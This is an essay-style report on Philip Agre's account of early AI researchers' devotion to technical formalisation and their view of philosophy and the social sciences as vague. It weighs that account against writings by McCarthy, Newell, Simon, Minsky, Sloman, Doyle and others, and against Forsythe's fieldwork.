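# Technical formalisation as AI's central value, and the view that philosophy and the social sciences are vague

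## What is technical formalisation, and what did Philip Agre say about its place in AI?

Technical formalisation means restating an idea in mathematics, logic or a computer program, so that explicit rules determine what follows from it. Artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people, has relied on it since the 1950s. Philip Agre, a computer scientist who had become a social scientist, wrote in "Toward a Critical Technical Practice" (1997) that AI researchers valued formalisation above all else, and that this led many of them to look down on fields that did without it. These researchers, he wrote, believed that philosophy and the social sciences made little progress because they had no exact methods like those of AI. This report calls that judgement the imprecision diagnosis. Whether it is fair depends a good deal on what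 formalising an idea achieves, most of which a toy example can show.

### A block with nothing on it

For decades AI researchers tried out their methods on the "blocks world", an imaginary table of toy blocks that a robot arm can pick up and stack. The arm can lift a block only if no other block sits on top of it. In English, a block is clear if nothing is on it. In logic:

clear(x) ≡ ¬∃y on(y, x)

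The formula means that x is clear exactly when (≡) it is not the case (¬) that some y (∃y) is on x.

Now suppose someone adds the fact on(b, a), meaning that block b is on block a. Something is on a, so a is not clear. Any person or machine that applies the rules of logic gets that answer without needing to know what a block is. It does not follow from on(b, a) alone that b is clear, because a third block could be on top of b. Most people picturing the scene would assume that b is clear, but in logic someone has to state that nothing is on b, or that the list of facts is complete. With formalisation, people have to write down assumptions that English speakers make without noticing, and this is a large part of what people like about it.

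The formula relates "clear" to "on" but does not settle what "on" means. For example, it doesn't specify whether a block that leans against another is on it. The logic works equally well if on(y, x) means that y is x's boss, in which case the "clear" people are the ones with no boss. Someone has to choose a reading, using ordinary language and considering actual blocks.

That choice can go wrong in practice. Alex Lascarides gives an example involving a table in lecture slides for an informatics course. The slides give a rule for moving a block b from x to y, which requires b and y to be clear beforehand and makes x clear afterwards. The rule works for moves between blocks. But when one block is moved off a crowded table, the rule implies that the table is clear, which is false. The rule also forbids putting a block on a table that already holds one. Lascarides adds a separate action for moves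 to the table and reinterprets "clear" as "there is space on b to hold a block", which makes the table always clear. Even then, a planning program can still use the old action for a move to the table without a further change.

The new reading differs from the formula above, which implies that a table with one block on it is not clear. The symbol stayed the same, but its meaning changed in an English sentence beside the logic. The logic is exact, but only after somebody has decided what the symbols stand for.

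### Formal, quantitative, working

People often confuse "formal" with two other terms of praise, "quantitative" and "working". An idea is formal when explicit rules fix its consequences, and quantitative when numbers express it. A program works when it does its task. The definition of "clear" is as formal as anything in algebra, though it contains no numbers. A hotel's guest rating of 4.2 out of 5 is quantitative but not formal, because no rule fixes what follows from it. A block-stacking program may work because a programmer kept adjusting it until the towers stood up, without anyone having written down what "clear" means. It is hard to say whether that programmer has formalised the idea, because explicit rules fix what the code does, but there may be no part of the code that represents clearness.

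The difference between formal and quantitative methods matters for early AI because outsiders tend to associate "technical" with statistics. Agre lists the methods that defined the field's first decades: mathematical logic, formal language theory (the study of grammars as systems of rules), search through the possible solutions to a problem, and programming with symbols. He points out that most of these were qualitative. In *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Paul Cohen (1991) similarly notes that the models researchers use to predict how their programs will behave can be qualitative accounts of what causes what. So the main complaint against philosophy was that it lacked, or seemed to lack, rules that force a conclusion, not that it lacked numbers.

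### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers also disagreed about how much mathematics their work needed, and called the two sides "neats" and "scruffies". Robert Abelson, a Yale psychologist, used these names in an address to the Cognitive Science Society (1981). He credited them to a colleague whom he did not name but thought easy to guess, presumably Roger Schank, the AI researcher who usually gets the credit. Neats want things orderly and predictable, while scruffies want life as it comes. Abelson meant this as a difference of temperament, and saw it in art, politics and child rearing as well as in science. He said that in the study of the mind, each camp refused to recognise the other. Scruffies thought the neats' science had nothing to do with cognition, and neats thought the scruffies' way of studying cognition was not scientific at all.

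Abelson preferred to start from the scruffy side, and one of his examples shows why. In the 1950s anthropologists found that they could describe the kinship terms of different societies exactly with a few components, such as sex and generation. They hoped to extend the method to culture and language more broadly. Abelson reported that very little in any language outside kin terms and pronouns turned out to be so tidy, and most people lost faith in the approach. A researcher who cares most about whether a subject can be formalised will tend to study subjects that can be.

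Within AI, the labels had a narrower sense. According to the conference abstract *Pluralizing Logics*, neats modelled knowledge in formal logic and aimed for systems that were sound and complete. A sound system never derives a falsehood from true premises, and a complete one can derive everything that follows from them. Scruffies wanted the system to work, even if its internals were messy. Poirier (2025) argues in *Neat Versus Scruffy* that researchers used such labels to shift legitimacy and authority towards certain designs, and in doing so drew the boundaries of the field.

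Agre thought the neats and scruffies still agreed on something more basic, which was that a running program was the proof. Neats might offer systematic mathematics and scruffies a persuasive demonstration, but both thought a proper result was a way of turning some task into a problem that a running computer could solve.

This is believable as an account of what researchers professed, but it needs qualifying as an account of what they did. Cohen's survey covered 150 of the 160 papers at AAAI-90, a national AI conference held in 1990. It put 104 papers in a "model-centred" group and 37 in a "system-centred" group, which Cohen associates with the neat and scruffy styles respectively. Eight papers did both. Of the model-centred papers, only a third described trials beyond a single illustrative example, and 25 dealt with models that nobody had yet turned into a program. Many system-centred papers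 also fell short of what researchers professed, since 41% described one example and no further trials.

One person did all the reading and sorting for the survey, and nobody checked how reliable the sorting was. 1990 is also rather late as evidence of the culture Agre entered as a student around the end of the 1970s. Still, by then a neat could evidently publish without a running program. Cohen does support Agre's account of the underlying belief. He complained that many researchers seemed to think building a system was both necessary and sufficient for claiming progress, and he thought they were dead wrong about "sufficient".

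### Agre's four claims

Agre went to college early to study mathematics. He drifted into computer science, partly because it helped pay his bills, and received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1988 for research in its AI laboratory. His dissertation was about everyday routine activity. The accompanying program improvised its next move, whereas a standard AI program would have made a plan and carried it out. He later left computing, became a social scientist interested in the politics of computers and networks, and taught at the University of California, Los Angeles.

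In the 1997 chapter, Agre recounts that passage and proposes a "critical technical practice", technical work that includes critical reflection on its own assumptions and language. Researchers still use this approach. *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, a 2025 paper, for example, adopts it as its overall method and lists others who have applied it to machine learning and to the design of computer interfaces.

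Before he gets to the proposal, Agre describes how the field saw itself. A few sentences there contain four separate claims:

1. Formalising things was the main activity of AI researchers and the thing they prized most.
2. They believed that no other way of thinking was as scientific or as productive.
3. The leading figures therefore tended to see AI as the inheritor of nearly everything that earlier thinkers had attempted.
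4. They judged that other fields fail through vagueness. Philosophy had come to nothing and the social sciences were barren, in both cases for want of exact methods like AI's.

One can accept the opening claim and reject the rest. A chemist can value the laboratory balance above every other instrument without looking down on historians. The opening claim itself holds only if "formalisation" is understood broadly. Cohen quotes Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two well-known builders of large knowledge-based programs, who warned that "premature mathematization keeps Nature's surprises hidden". They advised putting hypotheses into programs and seeing what happened. Agre's claim covers both camps because he plainly counts programs as formalisation. If he meant mathematics alone, he would be wrong about Lenat, Feigenbaum and the scruffies generally.

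The step from "best method" to "heir of intellectual history" assumes that earlier thinkers shared AI's goal of explaining how thinking works and lacked only the tools. Agre leaves this premise unstated, though he partly agrees with the account of AI's ancestry. *Computation and Human Experience*, his book from the same year, traces AI's picture of the mind back to Descartes, for whom mathematics was what the mind grasped best. The founders of computational psychology, as he tells it, added that the mind is itself mathematical. Masis (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, reads Agre as treating AI as "mathematized philosophy". Agre disagreed with his old colleagues about whether AI researchers knew what they had inherited, and thought that they mostly did not.

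In Agre's account, AI researchers considered other fields vague by nature. This is a much harsher judgment than "philosophers are often careless", because it implies that careful work within a field cannot make it precise and only formalising it can. Agre had thought this way himself. He recalls that his training taught him to hear language as either exact or hopelessly vague, and that his only task was to turn the vague kind into the exact kind. Malik and Malik (2022), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, quote his admission that he had absorbed the field's "taste for technical formalization" so deeply that he could read nontechnical fields only at a popular level. He knew the words, but he kept trying to read every text as the description of a mechanism.

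Agre calls these views extreme, but he also tells would-be critics to begin by appreciating the experiences that made the views so compelling. The main one was getting early programs to do things that no older mechanical theory of mind had come close to.

### A participant's memoir

Agre's evidence is his own recollection of what he often heard AI people say about philosophy and the social sciences. He names no speakers in that passage and gives no dates or counts. He presumably heard most of it at MIT, and he does not show that people talked the same way at Stanford or Carnegie Mellon. He describes his account as retrospective, and he wrote it after years of arguing with the people it describes and then leaving.

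Agre's account also gains credibility because he once shared the attitude, unlike most of AI's critics, and he takes care not to make his former colleagues look like fools or conspirators. People also tend to express scorn for other disciplines in conversation and leave it out of their papers, so a participant's memory may be the best record of some of it.

In the preface to *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre writes that many AI people held that a model "either works or does not work" and that philosophical arguments had no bearing on the matter. Some had come to regard their critics as "practically insane". The preface doesn't independently corroborate Agre's chapter, since he wrote both. Abelson's address to the Cognitive Science Society is an independent source, and it only partly agrees with Agre. Abelson confirms that one camp prized precision even at the expense of realism. But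 he also made fun of the belief that whatever is elegant must be true, in front of an audience of cognitive scientists, so the attitude had open opponents close to the field sixteen years before Agre's chapter appeared. His address doesn't help establish whether AI researchers despised philosophy and the social sciences in particular. What those researchers published under their own names is a better check on that.

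## What did AI researchers themselves say about philosophy and the social sciences?

AI's leaders often discussed other fields in proposals, manifestos and prefaces. Jansen points out in *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) that they wrote such texts for funding agencies, administrators, journalists and scientists in other fields. That audience gave them reason to boast about their own methods and be polite about everyone else's. Open scorn in print is therefore good evidence of what they thought, but polite silence is only weak evidence that they respected other fields.

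AI researchers took roughly three attitudes to philosophy and the social sciences. They wanted to replace a field's theories with programs, to make the field exact, or to learn from it. If Agre is right, the first two attitudes should be common and the third very rare.

### The Dartmouth proposal

AI got its name from a 1955 workshop proposal, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues suggested that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College testing the conjecture that people could, at least in principle, describe learning and all other parts of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate them. AI researchers therefore valued exact description from the start, but the four proposers only conjectured that it was possible, and they admitted that some of their own ideas were vague. For example, they speculated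 that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but acknowledged that nobody had formulated this very precisely or worked out any examples.

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project did not mention philosophy or the social sciences. John McCarthy, a Dartmouth mathematician who co-wrote it, recalled in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* (McCarthy, 1988) that he had not criticised anyone's way of studying human behaviour because he did not think it relevant. He wanted machines that could do certain tasks, and human behaviour was at most a clue to how they might do them. He did name two participants who studied human behaviour, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. His account fits poorly with Agre (1997), which describes the pioneers as mostly in revolt against behaviourism, the school of psychology that avoided talk of mental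 processes. McCarthy may have remembered his motives selectively, but the 1955 text supports his account.

### Programs as theories of the mind

Simon, one of AI's founders, had trained as a political scientist. In 1958 he, Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw published "Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving" in *Psychological Review*. They had written a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems in logic, and they offered it as a theory of how people solve problems. They held that explaining a piece of behaviour means specifying a program of simple steps that produces it. They added that describing thinking as a program removes the vagueness that had long troubled theories of thinking.

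This plainly criticises psychology as imprecise. But the three men were trying to make the field exact from within. They published the criticism in a psychologists' journal and wanted psychologists to adopt it.

In 1973 Newell made a different complaint in "You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win", his commentary on a set of papers by experimental psychologists. He admired the individual experiments but worried that they didn't fit together. Psychologists would discover a phenomenon and then ask an either-or question about it, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. Newell listed dozens of phenomena and some two dozen such oppositions, and he doubted that a few more decades of the same would produce a theory. He suggested building complete models of how people do a task, studying one complex task (such as chess) in depth, or writing a single program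 that could do many tasks.

Newell thought that psychologists lacked a way to combine the answers to their either-or questions, and he expected programs to provide one. His criticism does not depend on psychology being vague. The experiments produced exact measurements, and the questions were often clear enough. One can accept the criticism and still think that some other kind of theory would combine the answers.

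At MIT, where Agre later studied, Minsky and Papert came closer to the attitude he described. In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972), they proposed testing any theory of vision by whether one could use it to build a "Seeing Machine", and noted with some satisfaction that many traditional ideas in psychology and philosophy fail this test.

Minsky and Papert illustrated their approach with a familiar puzzle from intelligence tests: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these? A child who picks the right answer might explain that you move the big circle down to get from A to B, and move the big triangle "in the same way" to get from C to the answer. They found three gaps in this explanation as a theory: it leaves out how the child found the common pattern, relies on the listener to see that moving a circle and moving a triangle follow the same rule, and doesn't account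 for the many other descriptions that would have fitted A and B equally well.

T. G. Evans's 1964 program had to deal with all three. It described A and C, worked out how to change the description of A into one of B, and applied the same change to the description of C. If the result clearly matched one of the possible answers, the program chose it; otherwise, it started again with different descriptions. Minsky and Papert reported that it did about as well as fifteen-year-olds on standard tests. They conceded that, strictly speaking, this proved nothing about how people think, but they knew of no other kind of model that worked well enough to deserve serious study.

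The example is a good argument for using programs to find holes in an explanation, but a weaker one for using the Seeing Machine test to reject whole theories. A theory of vision may fail to yield a machine because it is vague, or because it answers a different question, such as the philosophical question of when we are entitled to trust our eyes.

Minsky and Papert also had complaints about psychology that had little to do with precision. They thought it odd that psychologists cared more about why an illusion makes a line look shorter than about why we see objects at all. They admired one psychologist, Jean Piaget, and hoped their project on children's learning would grow into a centre like his in Geneva.

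### What McCarthy wanted from philosophers

McCarthy had more to say about philosophy than any other founder of AI. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) introduced the wider field to the situation calculus, a way of describing in logic how actions change the world, and with it the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes observed that philosophers had failed to agree in 2,500 years, which looked bad for anyone who needed philosophy to write programs. Fortunately, they wrote, merely trying to put a philosophy into a program requires enough assumptions to rule out most philosophy as irrelevant.

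That is about as dismissive as anything Agre remembered hearing. Yet much of McCarthy and Hayes's paper is itself philosophy, including pages on what it means to say that a machine "can" do something it doesn't do.

McCarthy (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, held that philosophers could contribute to AI by treating some of their traditional topics in more detail, which would also help philosophy. In his review of the same year, he listed about a dozen philosophers and logicians whose work was relevant to AI, from Gottlob Frege to John Searle, but said that all these topics needed a more modest, more formal and more precise treatment than philosophers usually gave them. McCarthy (1996), in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, complained that no philosophical account of knowledge, free will or ethics was defined well enough to be the basis of a usable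 program.

McCarthy thought philosophy was imprecise, but in the 1996 essay he also thought some philosophers were precise in the wrong way. They wanted definitions of the form "x is a lemon if and only if...", and he thought many useful concepts have no such definition. We know lemons as small yellow fruit, but geneticists might breed large blue ones, and there could be good reasons to go on calling them lemons. He wrote that philosophers had no theory of approximate concepts, so their attempts to be precise had often led to "useless hair splitting".

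McCarthy was also unimpressed by one of the most formal theories philosophers had. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis had analysed sentences such as "if another car had come over the hill, there would have been a head-on collision". Roughly, this one is true if there is a collision in the possible worlds most like ours in which another car comes over the hill. Their analysis is as exact as most things in AI, but McCarthy did not think it would help anyone build a program that could form such sentences and learn from them. He was judging philosophy by whether he could program with it, and even an exact theory could fail that test.

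The 1996 essay ends with a section called "Philosophers! Help!" McCarthy credits philosophers with useful work on promises and other acts we perform by speaking, on what speakers imply without stating it, and on the logic of necessity and possibility. He then gives them some problems to work on, which suggests that he did not see philosophy only as a failed project. One problem is to say when an answer is responsive. If someone asks for Vladimir's telephone number, "Vladimir's wife's husband's telephone number" is correct but useless.

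### Sloman's charge of incompetence

Aaron Sloman was a philosopher at the University of Sussex who took up AI around 1969, after a colleague persuaded him that AI researchers were already doing what he was attempting in his papers, and doing it better. In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman (1978) predicted that within a few years philosophers who did not know the main developments in AI could fairly be accused of "professional incompetence". In the preface he extended the warning to psychologists, psychiatrists and educators. He also called the understanding of minds and societies "pathetically inadequate", because nobody could use current theories to design satisfactory schools, therapies or government policies.

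He argued that most old philosophical problems are about processes, such as perceiving, inferring and deciding. Philosophers had only common sense, logic and some physics to describe processes with, he said, and programming offered much richer concepts. He was claiming that philosophers lacked the concepts they needed, which is a little different from claiming that they wrote vaguely.

Sloman thought that many disciplines had too much mathematics of the wrong sort, which puts his view of social science nearly at odds with the usual picture of a technical critic. These disciplines had copied physics in looking for equations and correlations between numerical variables, and he suspected that this was strangling them. He wanted them to describe how people and institutions build and use symbols, which is closer to what many qualitative researchers would say they already do.

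Sloman, a trained philosopher, made the harshest judgement of social science in this group of texts, but he partly withdrew it. He wrote that early drafts of the book had contained many nasty comments on philosophy, psychology and social science, and that he had tried to remove them or tone them down because many came from his "ignorance and prejudice". He added that *Social Science as Sorcery*, by the sociologist Stanislav Andreski, had made many of his criticisms redundant. He also acknowledged large debts to Immanuel Kant, Ludwig Wittgenstein and other philosophers.

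### Doyle turns the charge on AI

Jon Doyle, who trained at MIT and moved to Carnegie Mellon, wanted more formalisation than any of these authors. In *What is Rational Psychology?* (1983), he proposed to study minds as Isaac Newton had studied motion, by choosing the right mathematical concepts and proving what follows from them. By "a psychology" he meant any specification of how an agent is built and behaves, so even a vending machine has one. He hoped to classify all possible minds, much as algebraists classify the structures called groups.

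Doyle aimed the charge of vagueness mainly at AI, though he sounds like the kind of person Agre had in mind. He wrote that AI's accepted vocabulary was "about as precise as that of poetry". He thought this was why AI researchers so often failed to understand each other's work and kept reinventing the same ideas. His list of fields that had already done the kind of work he wanted began with logic and mathematical economics, including game theory and the theory of how groups make choices. He credited AI with "only a few smaller topics", so by his account parts of social science were ahead of it.

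He also disagreed with colleagues who treated a running program as the proof of an idea. When people kept asking whether he had implemented his work yet, he replied that they might as well ask whether he had implemented the laws of physics. He wondered what anyone could learn from a program that simulated a speculation about human thought, except about the speculation itself. Newell and Simon could answer that they compared their programs' behaviour with that of people solving the same problems. AI researchers who all prized exactness could still disagree about what counted as exact work.

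### AI as a kind of philosophy

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988) that "AI is, in large measure, philosophy". He was answering Hilary Putnam, another philosopher, who had argued that AI was a branch of engineering and had taught philosophers nothing important about the mind. Dennett compared AI projects to thought experiments. A philosopher who imagines how a mind might work can skip the awkward details, but a programmer has to fill in at least some of them before the program will run. He observed that philosophers are rarely disappointed by the results of their own thought experiments, whereas this "happens all the time in AI".

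Dennett partly agreed that philosophy was too imprecise. He suspected that philosophers had made little sense of the mind because they were too abstract and paid too little attention to plausible mechanisms. But he pointed out that AI's logicians got the idea of capturing everyday knowledge in axioms from the creators of modern logic, several of whom were philosophers. AI had therefore borrowed some of its most important exact methods from philosophy, which is hard to reconcile with the view that philosophy fails because it lacks them.

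He also described a 1978 debate at Tufts University in which, unusually, the AI researchers were the ones willing to accept messy explanations. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked AI, and Roger Schank and Terry Winograd defended it. Schank thought that people might understand conversation using hundreds or thousands of improvised tricks. Chomsky eventually conceded that this could be true, but said that psychology would then not be "interesting". He wanted either a few deep laws, as in physics, or no laws at all, in which case he would rather learn about the mind from novels. Marvin Minsky replied from the audience that psychology could turn out to be like engineering.

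Dennett was a sympathetic outsider, so his account does not show what most AI researchers believed. He does record that the disdain was mutual. Philosophers, he wrote, tended to look on AI projects as they would on someone who keeps trying to square the circle after it has been proved impossible.

### Discovery programs and the sociology of science

AI researchers paid less attention to sociologists than to philosophers. One of the fuller responses is McCarthy's 1988 review of a collection of essays on AI by philosophers, sociologists and historians. He allowed that the sociology of AI research might have some intellectual interest, "though surely less than that of AI itself". His main complaint was that several contributors had not done their research. One had written about the Dartmouth project without interviewing the participants, nearly all of whom were alive, or looking for documents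 from the time. McCarthy recommended consulting old grant proposals and referees' reports, and suggested counting doctoral theses to find out which approaches had dominated.

McCarthy was most polite about the sociologist Harry Collins, who had described a cricket match in which one side accidentally had an extra man on the field. The rules did not settle what to do, so the official in charge had to rely on a sense of fairness and on what players and spectators would accept. Collins doubted that a machine could do this. McCarthy liked the example and treated it as a problem for AI to solve.

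A year later the philosopher Peter Slezak started a much bigger argument with "Scientific Discovery by Computer as Empirical Refutation of the Strong Programme", published in *Social Studies of Science*. He attacked a school of sociologists who looked for social causes of scientists' beliefs, whether true or false. His evidence was a group of programs that rediscovered scientific laws, the best known of which was BACON, by Pat Langley, Simon and colleagues.

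BACON looked for patterns in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other. If one rose as the other fell, it tried multiplying them. If something stayed constant, it had found a law. Suppose that the table gives the distance D of three imaginary planets from their sun and the time P that each takes to go round it:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
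| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D by D/P and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

Slezak argued that a computer has no class interests, rivals or career, so if it can derive a scientific law from data, social causes are not needed to explain the law's content, and the sociologists' theory is false. He was proposing to replace a theory in social science with a computational one, and he claimed to have done the decisive experiment.

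The journal printed replies alongside the article. Collins objected that BACON had not worked in isolation from society, because people had decided which quantities mattered, cleaned up the measurements, and recognised the output as Kepler's law. In the table above, for example, most of the work of getting from the night sky to a law is done once someone has filled in the columns for D and P. Another sociologist, Augustine Brannigan, argued that "discovery" is a status that a community gives to a result, so a program that produces the same formula centuries later has not done what Kepler did. Slezak answered his critics in the same issue, and Simon later joined the debate to defend the discovery programs.

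Collins's objection seems to defeat the claim of a decisive refutation, because the data already contained the social influence that the experiment was meant to exclude. But it doesn't establish that social causes explain the law's content. The step from the numbers in the table to D³/P² is the same whoever takes it, and Slezak was entitled to ask what a sociologist could add to the explanation of that step. The dispute is mixed evidence for Agre. Slezak did use AI to declare a social science theory refuted, but he was a philosopher, and he thought the theory was definite enough to be false.

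### An anthropologist in the laboratory

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe provides a check that doesn't depend on AI researchers' publications or Agre's memory. Starting in 1986, she spent several years as a participant observer in American laboratories, mostly at universities, that built expert systems. These programs give advice by applying rules taken from human specialists such as doctors. She published two papers about this work in 1993, "Engineering Knowledge" and "The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence".

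When Forsythe asked the builders about their work, they talked about writing programs and solving problems. She saw them spend much of their time in meetings, answering messages, teaching and looking after the laboratory, but they tended not to count this as real work. They had a similarly narrow idea of knowledge, treating it as something in an individual expert's head that could be extracted and written down as rules. Forsythe thought much of what experts know is unspoken and depends on the setting and the people they work with.

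Someone had to interview the expert, often for many hours, to extract the rules. The builders generally found this tedious and did not think it required training, though an anthropologist would regard interviewing as a skilled method with known pitfalls. They hardly recognised that they were relying on a basic technique of the social sciences, which fits Agre's account fairly well. Forsythe's own profession was being slighted, and expert-system builders were only one part of AI, but she observed them at work when they were not trying to impress a funding agency.

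### How far Agre's generalisation holds

Agre's report about MIT seems to apply more widely. McCarthy at Stanford, Newell and Simon at Carnegie Mellon, and Sloman at Sussex each at some point described another field as lacking concepts exact enough for its problems, and expected programming or formal logic to help.

Contempt is easier to find in AI researchers' polemics than in their scholarly work. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft reply to the philosopher, mocks the "intrusion" of a metaphysics journal into control engineering. *The Fifth Generation*, a popular book by Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, is ruder. The New York Review of Books picked out a passage about intellectuals who "live in a dream world" and haven't the faintest idea what is happening. Even there, the charge is ignorance of computing rather than vagueness.

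Agre reported that AI researchers believed other fields were vague by nature, and this is the part of his report that fits these texts worst. McCarthy asked philosophers for help, Doyle thought some economists had already become exact, and Sloman wanted philosophers to learn programming. None of this would make sense if they had thought the fields could not be fixed. They did usually assume that AI should set the standard for fixing them. When McCarthy gave philosophers a list of problems, he chose ones he needed solved to build an intelligent machine.

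## Why did formal methods seem so much better to people building AI systems?

Agre explains AI researchers' strong trust in their own methods partly through the history of the 1940s and 1950s, and partly through the experience of staying up all night to get a program to run. His account explains why they held this belief, but not whether they were right. One way to judge that is to look at a case where formalising an idea revealed a mistake. A famous example in AI is the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it, but the formal description leaves open whether the victim dies.

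### Machines that seemed to have purposes

During the Second World War, engineers built servomechanisms, devices that keep measuring their own error and correcting it. One kind aimed a gun by repeatedly sensing where the target was and pushing the gun in the direction needed to hit it. Psychologists such as George Miller noticed that they could describe this in the words people use about each other, saying that the gun pursued a goal, was aware of its surroundings and anticipated the future. Agre calls such words "intentional vocabulary".

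Engineers also had the mathematics of the device, and could switch it on and watch it work. In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre describes this as a combination of metaphor, mathematics and machinery, in which an everyday word about minds comes with a formula and a working machine. He finds the same combination in two other technologies of the period. Psychologists used methods for picking a faint signal out of noise to talk about perceiving differences, and information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, to talk about communication.

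Agre points out that behaviourism was itself a reaction to vagueness. Earlier psychologists had studied the mind by introspection, and their findings were hard to pin down and reproduce. Psychologists who rebelled against behaviourism and wanted to bring thoughts back into the field therefore had to show that they could discuss them exactly, and a gun that "anticipated" was a good start. If Agre is right, the complaint about vagueness is older than AI. The psychologists who overthrew behaviourism kept its standard of exactness and applied it to thoughts, which behaviourists had refused to discuss.

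The computer made the approach far more general, because a programmer can get a computer to carry out any finite piece of mathematics, while a servomechanism embodies only one. Thomas Hobbes and later philosophers had also described thinking as a mechanical process, but they could only propose what the machinery they knew about might do. Descartes avoided that limit by placing the mind outside the mechanical world, so he could lay down elaborate rules for reasoning without explaining what physical thing would follow them. AI's founders could write equally elaborate rules and have a machine follow them.

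McCarthy's recollections of Dartmouth suggest that this part of the story fits him badly, but Agre describes the founders as a mix of psychologists and people with a more abstract interest in intelligence.

### Military money and the closed world

Much of the money for this research came from the American armed forces. According to Agre, military research agencies gave the new AI laboratories very little detailed direction for over twenty years. Broad topics such as planning, vision and learning suited both the agencies and the researchers. An official could easily explain why the military might want machines that plan, while a graduate student could treat planning as a purely intellectual puzzle.

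Agre thinks the two sides got on so well because they shared a picture of the world, which he calls the "closed world", a term he takes from the historian Paul Edwards. In this picture the whole world is one large technical system, and people are components whose minds analyse information and pass on commands. In *Eindämmung* (1996), a German text based on his book *The Closed World*, Edwards connects the idea to containment, the American policy of resisting communism everywhere. The word "containment" suggests a sealed container surrounded by American military power. Someone who sees the world as a technical system has little reason to suspect that a formal description of it leaves out anything important.

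Agre thinks it unfair to the founders of AI to say that they prized formal methods because the military paid for them, but he also rejects the claim that the field was intellectually independent. Edwards takes a similar view of SAGE, the computerised air defence system that the United States built in the 1950s. In remarks quoted on the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* page, he says that SAGE began among academic scientists and engineers, not with military imperatives, though the military funded it.

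Agre writes that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master", and his own education is an example. The Hertz Foundation, which existed to support military research, paid for his first five years as a graduate student. Its officers made the students listen to some lunchtime speeches by Edward Teller, the physicist known for the hydrogen bomb, but they also knowingly gave fellowships to several opponents of militarism. While on his fellowship, Agre spent many months reading phenomenology and literary theory alongside his technical work.

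The money also let AI become rather inward-looking. Researchers shared results through internal reports, a conference held every two years and the ARPANET, the military-funded forerunner of the internet. The main laboratories put little emphasis on journals, and students often never learned to write for them. This isolation probably helped protect the belief in formal methods, though Agre doesn't claim that it did. If researchers had needed philosophers' or sociologists' approval to get published, they would have had to answer more of their objections. Newell and Simon had to make their case to psychologists when they published in a psychology journal.

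### What the early programs showed

Hobbes thought reasoning was a kind of calculation, but he had no machine that reasoned. Within about fifteen years of the start of AI, researchers had programs that proved theorems, solved puzzles and did the analogy questions from intelligence tests. Agre calls these demonstrations incomparably more sophisticated than the mechanistic philosophy of even a short time before. The people who had stayed up late getting the programs to work expected the same rate of progress for another ten, twenty or thirty years. Agre thinks critics who objected that the machines were not "really" reasoning often missed that nobody had been able to build machines that did these things before.

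The comparison flatters AI, though, because it sets programs against earlier mechanical theories of the mind, which most philosophers were not trying to produce.

The early tasks were also unusually well suited to formal methods. Newell and Simon worked on logical proofs and puzzles, where a list of symbols can capture everything that affects the outcome. Success on these was weak evidence that the same methods would soon work for tasks like cooking dinner, where that isn't possible.

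### Precise and wrong, or vague and right

Agre emphasizes the daily experience of programming. If a method doesn't work on some task, vague wording can't make it work. Agre calls this the "obstinacy" of technical work, and he thinks it made researchers' hunches feel solid in a way that, to them, philosophical and literary research never could.

In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre writes that computer people would "rather get it precise and wrong than vague and right". There is a sensible case for this preference. Someone can find where a precise idea goes wrong and fix that part, whereas people may agree with a vague idea for years while each has a different version in mind. A programmer also can't work out what to build from a vague idea, even if it is right. Agre had some sympathy with this view. He considered programming a valuable way of learning about the world, and wrote that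 on good days it offered "a glimpse of reality itself".

He also described the policy's drawbacks. To get an idea running, a programmer has to make many arbitrary decisions that have little to do with the question. Researchers therefore simplify heavily and concentrate on easy cases, and people from other fields find the results absurd. The policy also makes researchers conservative, because they distrust any idea they cannot yet turn into a program, however good it is.

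Besides, a computer requires precision only in some respects. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky (1967) observed in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* that a programmer must follow the grammar of a programming language exactly but remains free in what to express with it. A missing bracket may stop a program from running, but a program may run perfectly well even if its author only half understands the idea behind it, or describes it with a word like "planning", which has both a narrow technical meaning and a very broad everyday one.

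Agre found that the feeling of running into reality could also mislead him, because some of the resistance he felt came from his training. As a new graduate student, he tried to do original work on how machines could learn concepts. Every attempt led him back to mathematics that others had already worked out, in which all the possible definitions of a concept form a structure called a lattice and a learner moves around it as evidence comes in. This mathematics seemed inescapable to him. Fifteen years later he still thought it was, but only for someone who shared the assumptions about concepts, evidence and learning that AI researchers of the time had taught him.

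### Commitment to a method

Finally, Agre argues that AI researchers were loyal to a method rather than to any particular theory. They expected each mechanism they built to prove inadequate eventually, but considered it useful if it revealed problems and improved their intuitions about what to build next. They thought machine intelligence was possible because people are physical things, and this gave them no reason to insist on one type of program.

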